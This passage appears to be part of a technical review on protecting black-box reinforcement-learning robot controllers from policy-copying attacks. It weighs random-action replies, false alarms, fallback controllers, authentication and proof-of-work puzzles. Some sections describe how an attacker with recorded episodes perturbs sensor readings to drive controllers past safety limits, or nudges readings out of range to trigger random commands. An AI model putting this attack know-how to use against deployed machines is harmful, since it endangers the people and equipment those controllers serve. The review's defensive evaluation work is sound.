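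They did not test the idea. Its weakness is that every action in the recording is still nearly as good as the best one, so a copy that learned the same random mixture would earn as much reward as the defended controller. The randomness would mainly force the attacker to collect a longer recording. It might do more harm to a copy with continuous actions, which could average two good actions into a bad one.

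### Random episodes in the recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing random data against an attacker with recordings. It attacks controllers that learn to do a task within a safety limit, such as a maximum speed. The attacker trains a substitute policy, but only as a step toward making the controllers break that limit.

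For each victim, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes, or 6,000 steps on four of the five simulated tasks. The attacker sent no queries to the victim, but could practise in a matching environment that reported the task reward. The attacker used all this to train three models:

- a substitute policy;
- a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action;
- a score that separates states in the safe recordings from states that the attacker's own policy reached.

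While the victim was running, the attacker slightly changed its sensor readings so that the three models predicted a high score at the next step.

The attack often worked very well. In CarRun, a simulated task in which a car has to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, the attack raised the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step episode from 0.1 to 257 at the largest change allowed. Across the simulated tasks, it did more damage than random changes of the same size in 12 of 15 conditions. It also drove a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random changes did so in none of five runs.

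The physical robot's policy received 130 numbers, 128 of them from a network that compresses the camera image. Someone who had to guess valid inputs would rarely pass a range check here. If each number had a 90% chance of being in range, about one query in 900,000 would be valid. Fan and colleagues' attacker had recordings and did not need to guess. Such an attacker could even exploit the random-action rule by pushing a sensor reading that is already near its limit slightly past it, which would make the policy issue a random command.

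Fan and colleagues then corrupted the recordings before the attacker trained on them. They tried two levels of noise in the states, one level of noise in the actions, and sets in which 25% or 50% of the episodes came from a random policy. They tested these five schemes at three sizes of attack on three tasks. They reported the results as ranges across the schemes, with no separate figure for random episodes.

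On DroneCircle, a simulated drone task, spoiled recordings reduced the number of unsafe steps in 14 of 15 cases, to between 15% and 70% of the number with clean recordings. On CarCircle, the range was 71% to 125%. On DroneRun, spoiled recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at the two smaller sizes, where the attack with clean recordings had done worse than random changes and so had plenty of room to improve. Fan and colleagues conclude that spoiled recordings do not protect consistently.

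The limited evidence on copying is more favourable to random data. On DroneCircle, a policy that imitated the clean recordings earned a return of 740, while policies that imitated the spoiled ones earned between −6 and 387. That range appears to cover all five schemes, and if it does, even the least effective scheme cut the copy's return by about half. This is consistent with the low returns of copies trained on random answers, but it comes from a single task, and most of the schemes added noise instead of random episodes.

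A random episode also reveals more than a random answer does, because a random policy controls the machine, so the states are real and the recording shows what each action led to. An attacker can learn from this how the machine moves, perhaps better than from careful driving, because random actions cover more possibilities. The random-action rule doesn't reveal this, since its random answers are for out-of-range states and nobody carries them out. It can also spoil a much larger share of the data. Fan and colleagues left at least half of the episodes intact, whereas about 97% of the first answers were random in the illustrative Hopper example.

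An attacker could probably also remove the random episodes. A random policy usually does its task badly, and this attacker knows the task reward, so the random episodes should stand out by their low scores. If half of 20 episodes were random, ten good ones would remain. On the simulated drone and car tasks, that is 3,000 steps, within the range that Behzadan and Hsu used on their simpler task. Fan and colleagues' attacker trained on all the episodes without filtering them.

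Even a perfectly protected policy might not be safe from this kind of sabotage, because the attacker doesn't need recordings of the victim. When Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with recordings of a different policy for the same task, the median damage over 11 pairs of policies was 1.03 times the damage done with the victim's own recordings.

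## Measuring the cost to legitimate users

Zhuang and colleagues argue that their defence has no downside for legitimate users, because a valid query still gets the policy's own action. This is true by definition for a machine that never leaves its training range. But they did not measure the defended policy's return or its false-alarm rate, so their results don't show how well a real machine would stay within that range.

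### How a genuine state ends up out of range

A robot policy in the real world inevitably meets unfamiliar conditions that make its behaviour unreliable, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on monitoring such policies. Some of those conditions will also push a sensor reading outside the range seen in training.

Broken sensors push a legitimate user's queries out of range most abruptly. Many industrial sensors report a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a cut wire is easy to recognise because it gives zero, which is outside that range. A defended policy that received this value would answer with a random action. If one sensor out of 17 fails, every command is random until someone fixes it. At 50 commands a second, that is 250 random commands in five seconds. An undefended policy might also do badly, but it would still act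 on 16 correct inputs.

Wear and new operating conditions develop more slowly and can keep legitimate queries out of range for hours. Suppose a cooling system was trained on outdoor temperatures of up to 34 °C, and a heatwave brings 36 °C all afternoon. The defence would replace every setting with a random one when the building most needs cooling. Rare events such as a shove or a stumble last only a moment, but they need a good response at once. In each case the false alarms come when control is already difficult, so an average over ordinary operation will understate the harm.

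### The chance of a new extreme

False alarms would occur even if nothing about the machine changed. Suppose that the states in training and in deployment are independent draws from one distribution. For one component, take N training values and one new value. Each of these N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. A state with n components has 2n limits, and the chance that a new state breaks at least one of them is therefore at most

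2n / (N + 1).

For the 17 components of Walker2D or HalfCheetah and a million training states, this is 0.0034% per step.

A longer run is more likely to cross a limit. Among N training values and M new ones, the largest is one of the new ones with probability M/(N + M). With a million training states and 1,000 new steps, the chance of crossing is about 0.1% for each limit and about 3% for at least one of the 34. With 100,000 training states, it is about 1% for each limit. The chance of crossing at least one is then about 29% if the limits are independent, and at most 34% however they are related.

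| Training states | Chance per step (at most) | Chance over 1,000 steps | Expected false alarms in a day at 50 steps a second (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.034% | 29% | 1,469 |
| 1 million | 0.0034% | 3% | 147 |
| 10 million | 0.00034% | 0.3% | 15 |
| 100 million | 0.000034% | 0.03% | 1.5 |

Even a very low rate of random commands per step can add up to more than a hundred a day. To expect no more than one a day, the owner of a 17-component controller needs about 34 days of data, or two days per component, recorded at the controller's step rate.

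### Why real trajectories differ

Consecutive states of a machine resemble each other, so a million steps contain much less information than a million independent draws. Suppose the steps come from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and that a new episode is statistically like the old ones. The new episode then breaks a given limit with probability 1/1,001, and at least one of the 34 limits with probability at most 3.4%, nearly the same as before. But an episode that breaks a limit may stay beyond it for hundreds of steps, so the rate per step can be far above 0.0034%, and the random commands arrive in long runs.

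The training states also come from a policy that keeps changing. Its clumsy early movements widen the range, which makes false alarms rarer. But HalfCheetah is rewarded for running fast, so it probably reaches its highest speeds late in training, and only the last part of the data helps set the upper limit for speed.

The calculation also leaves out feedback. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a framework for testing detectors of unusual states, starts from the premise that a policy's actions affect its future inputs by changing the next state. A random command after one false alarm can push the machine further out of range and cause the next false alarm.

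Tests on two of the three simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, would miss much of the harm to legitimate users. Their Gymnasium versions limit every velocity reading to between -10 and 10, and end the episode when the robot tips or drops too far. The episode would often end before the robot reached a state outside the training range. HalfCheetah has neither rule, so it would be a more informative test of how much the defence harms legitimate users.

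### Widening the range

An owner can reduce false alarms by adding a margin to each interval. If a component follows a bell curve and its limits come from a million values, moving every limit 10% further from the middle makes false alarms about 12 times rarer. If extreme values are more common, so that the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x³, the same margin reduces false alarms by about 25%.

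The same margin gives a 17-component box about five times the volume (1.1¹⁷ ≈ 5), so an attacker whose guessed range is much wider than the box gets about five times as many genuine answers. In the earlier Hopper illustration, just under 3% of the attacker's first queries were in range. Doubling the widths of the torso's angle and height intervals would raise this to about 11%. No reasonable margin covers the readings from a cut wire or a sensor stuck at its maximum.

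### False alarms in learned detectors

A detector that examines the whole state, or several states in sequence, could catch impossible combinations of values that a box lets through, but recent measurements suggest it would also raise many more false alarms.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The paper's new detector learns how a state normally follows from the previous state and action, and gives a higher score to transitions that look abnormal. It had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 15, flagging 12.8% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. If such a detector triggered random actions, it would replace about 128 commands with random ones in an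 ordinary 1,000-step episode. An owner could raise the threshold to reduce these false alarms, but would then miss more abnormal states.

Calibrating the threshold on normal data from one environment doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate in another. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal data from one simulator, which should produce about 1% false alarms. In a second simulator, the measured rate was 1% on flat ground but up to 7% on rough ground. These rates are per window of data, not per step. A false alarm in that system wasted a round of retraining and could make the policy drift, which is less harmful than a random command.

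*SAFECAST* (2026) studies the same difficulty in robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions. Its designers used recorded runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a task. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but conditions in use may differ from those in the recordings. The range test has the same weakness because its limits describe the training data, and the owner can learn how well they fit the deployed machine only by measuring it in use.

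### A wrong command is worse than a wrong label

Zhuang points out that errors compound in control but mostly do not in image classification, where mislabeling one photograph does not affect the next. Random draws also often produce extreme actions, which can make a machine unstable. The chance that at least one component of a random action is within 0.1 of its limit is 27% for Hopper, which has three motors, and 47% for the other two robots, which have six each.

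A small example shows how much the reply can matter. Let x be the tilt of a balancing machine and u its motor command, between −1 and 1. At each step,

next x = 1.1x + 0.1u.

Without a command, the tilt grows by 10% a step. The valid range is −0.5 to 0.5, and a gust pushes the tilt to 0.52. A full push back, u = −1, reduces it to 0.472. A random command brings it back into range in one step only 14% of the time. If the random commands continue, the machine gets back into range about 18% of the time in total and otherwise falls. Once the tilt passes 1, even a full push cannot reduce it. On average this happens after seven steps, or 0.14 seconds at 50 steps a second.

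Clamping would keep this machine from falling if the policy already pushes back at full strength at a tilt of 0.5. Switching the motor off would be worse than a random command, because the machine would then always fall. For a heater, though, off is usually a safe setting, while a random one might be full power. The owner therefore has to choose a reply to invalid states that suits the particular machine, not just one that confuses an attacker.

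### Fallback controllers and alarms

According to Mittag and colleagues, an agent that recognises unfamiliar conditions can defer, intervene or revert to a safe controller. For the balancing machine, the safe controller might be a simple hand-written rule that pushes against the tilt. For a cooling plant, it might hold the last good setting and call an operator.

False alarms still occur with a fallback controller, but each one does much less harm. If the fallback performs nearly as well as the policy for a few seconds, 147 brief interventions a day may be tolerable. An alarm also lets someone find and replace a failed sensor. Random actions make the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator sees only a machine behaving erratically.

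Safety and secrecy conflict here because a recognisable fallback action reveals the range just as a refusal does. The owner can send the alarm through a separate channel, but the action still has to reach the machine. The conflict disappears only if the owner can tell the machine's queries from everyone else's.

### Separating the plant's traffic

Authentication is the usual way to check that readings come from a legitimate machine. The machine and the server share a secret key. With every set of readings, the machine sends a counter and a short code computed from the readings, the counter and the key. The server recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two differ. The counter stops an attacker from reusing a recorded message.

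The server can then send the fallback action to an authenticated machine in an unusual state and alert its operator, while refusing every unauthenticated query, whether in range or not. Refusing all unauthenticated queries reveals nothing about the range, so Zhuang's objection to refusals doesn't apply. It also withholds the genuine answers that the random-action rule gives to any stranger who sends an in-range query. The unprotected robot servers that Gong and colleagues describe would benefit far more from authentication than from random answers.

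Authentication helps less when the attacker has the key. Someone who steals it can send invented states and watch for fallback actions, though the owner may notice two senders using the same counter values. A customer who wants to copy the policy is harder to stop, because the customer's machine is entitled to genuine answers. Random answers to invalid queries would not help much against that customer either. They fit best in a service that has to answer strangers, or as a second barrier after a key has leaked.

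The order of queries is another clue. A real machine's next state follows from its last state and action, whereas the simulated attacker draws each query independently. A detector like Mittag and colleagues' might therefore recognise such an attack within a few queries. Their detector scores a transition in about 1.7 microseconds, which is fast enough for any robot. Nobody seems to have tried it for this purpose, and an attacker who replays recorded trajectories would probably evade it. The owner would also need to track each sender separately, so that the attacker's queries did not make the plant's own sequence look abnormal.

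### Charging computation instead of changing answers

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that leaves every answer correct but requires suspicious users to do extra computation. Before the server releases an answer, the user's computer must find a string that, when added to the server's text and put through a hash function, gives a result starting with k zero bits. This takes the user 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with one.

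To set the difficulty, the server estimates how much information each user has extracted. The owner trains many models, 250 for handwritten digits, and has them vote on each query. When the models disagree, the server counts the query as revealing a lot of information. It adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with a legitimate user's expected total after the same number of queries. The required time grows as 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference between the two totals.

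The table shows some of the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the answers.

| Images | Sender's inputs | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Legitimate user's images | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Attacker with valid images | 8,000 | 59 | 67 | 99.5% |
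| MNIST | Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Legitimate user's images | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker with valid images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker with unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 64.0% |

Attackers with unrelated photographs waited about six hours or more for answers that took a minute or two without the method. Attackers with valid images waited 14% longer on MNIST and 24% longer on CIFAR-10, and got the best copies, though they also trained on an equal number of images without answers. Like the range test, the method therefore penalises people who don't know what normal inputs look like and has little effect on those who do.

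False alarms from a proof-of-work defence do less harm than random actions, because the legitimate user waits longer but still gets the right answer. For a controller, though, a late answer may be useless. At 50 commands a second, each command must arrive within 20 milliseconds. On a computer that makes a million attempts a second, a puzzle with 14 zero bits takes about 16 milliseconds on average, but solving times vary so much that about 30% of solutions would miss the deadline. With ten zero bits, the average falls to one millisecond and misses become extremely rare. However, five million queries would then take the attacker only about 85 minutes of computing, which is a weak deterrent.

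An owner could exempt authenticated machines and require puzzles from everyone else, although refusing everyone else may be easier. If the server set the difficulty separately for each query, an attacker could also use it to test whether a state was in range, since unusual states would get harder puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting difficulty per query to protect against people who spread their queries over many accounts, but leave this for future work. The measure they use to set difficulty also relies on models voting for classes, so a controller with continuous actions would need a different one.

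In tests, attackers who knew about the puzzles usually made a worse copy when they chose queries with a low expected cost. Knowing the exact cost of each query did not help them much either, because valid images all cost about the same. These results give some confidence that attackers without valid inputs cannot easily avoid the cost.

### Plotting the user's loss against the attacker's

Judging whether a defence is worthwhile requires two numbers, which Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) plot on one graph in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*. The horizontal axis is the server's utility, which is 1 minus the average error that the defence adds to a legitimate user's answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The vertical axis is the adversary's utility, which is 1 minus the copy's average error relative to the true model. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives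 a point, and a set of such points is an adversary-benignity curve. Owners want points towards the lower right, where the server's utility is high and the adversary's is low.

In a simple classification example, one pairing of defence and attack gave the point (0.86, 0.92). The defence made 14% of the user's answers wrong, yet the copy was wrong only 8% of the time. Another pairing gave (0.98, 0.90), so 2% of the user's answers were wrong and the copy was wrong 10% of the time. This does not prove that the second defence is better, because the attacker's choice of queries also differed.

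Xian and colleagues also analyse a defence that closely resembles random actions. The server answers truthfully outside some region S and picks one of two labels at random inside it. If a share 2ε of the queries falls in S, half of those get the wrong label, so the server's utility is 1 − ε. The attacker cannot tell the true model from one that gives the opposite answer everywhere in S. If it picks one of the two models at random, its error is either 0 or 2ε, which averages ε. Its utility is also 1 − ε, so the point lies on the diagonal. With ε = 0.1, the user and the attacker both get 90% utility.

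The result assumes that the attacker's queries and the test inputs come from the same distribution. Applied to a controller, it suggests a limit on the claim that the defence does not harm legitimate users. If the machine never visits the out-of-range states S, ε is zero, and the defence affects neither the user nor an attacker who queries the machine's real states. Moving S into the normal range would hinder informed attackers, but it would also give the machine random commands.

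Published experiments agree fairly well with the diagonal. Xian and colleagues tested a defence that flips labels near a classifier's decision boundary with 48% probability. Their plotted results are about (0.90, 0.62) after 1,000 queries and move towards (0.80, 0.80) as the number of queries rises to 20,000, so a test with few queries can make a defence look better than it is. When they optimised the attacker's queries against a set of possible defences, almost all the points for a digit classifier lay above the diagonal, which favours the attacker.

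Xian and colleagues leave bounds for other kinds of error, and attackers with side information, to future research. Both matter for controllers. Later work on image classifiers, such as QUEEN and MISLEADER, reports the accuracy of the owner's model beside that of the copy, which gives much the same comparison. For a control policy, the natural plot has the defended policy's return on the horizontal axis and the copy's return on the vertical axis, each divided by the undefended policy's return. Zhuang and colleagues measured only the copy's return, so their results give only each point's vertical position.

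### A test of the utility claim

The defense's effect on legitimate users is easy to measure in simulation. The owner starts by running the ordinary policy and recording which states the range test would reject, without changing any actions. This gives the rate of false alarms per step, the share of episodes with at least one, and the longest run of consecutive false alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which monitors robot policies, counts false alarms only in episodes that end in success. That works for a passive monitor, but an alarm that triggers random actions may turn a success into a failure, which would remove the episode from the count.

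Next, the defended policy runs from the same starting states with the same random seeds, so that each episode can be compared with an undefended one. The difference in return shows how much the defence reduces performance. The test needs enough episodes for false alarms to appear. Zhuang and colleagues averaged each return over eight episodes, and with a 3% chance of a false alarm per episode, eight episodes would contain none about three times in four.

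Comparing twins also avoids an error that Mittag and colleagues found in detector testing. Scores often drift upwards during a normal episode, so comparing late steps with early ones can suggest a fault that isn't there. Eight of their 15 detectors appeared to find anomalies in normal runs. In an earlier test, one detector's performance fell from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, when they compared its scores with those from normal runs at the same time step.

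Researchers should then repeat the same runs under changed conditions: a dead sensor, a reading with a constant offset, a heavier load, worn joints, a shove. They should fix the severity of each change before they see how the defence performs, as Mittag and colleagues did for their detectors. They should also train several policies from scratch, because the training range varies between training runs. They should test clamping, random actions and refusal with a fallback under the same conditions.

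Average return can hide a rare disaster, so an evaluation should record the worst outcomes separately, such as falls, collisions, and time spent beyond a safe temperature or speed. Even if 1,000 episodes pass without a fall, the true fall rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that falls happen in fewer than one episode in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a fall.

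Finally, the tests should include attackers who know about the defence. One would send each query twice and discard the answers that change. Another would start from ten minutes of recorded sensor data. Each attack should be run with many random seeds, because an owner cares about the best copy an attacker might get as well as the average one. Repeating the attacks with the training range, a 10% margin and a 50% margin would give several points for each attack on the graph. If the copy's return stays near 100% for informed attackers at every width, no choice of range will protect the policy from them, and any false alarms will disrupt legitimate users for no benefit.
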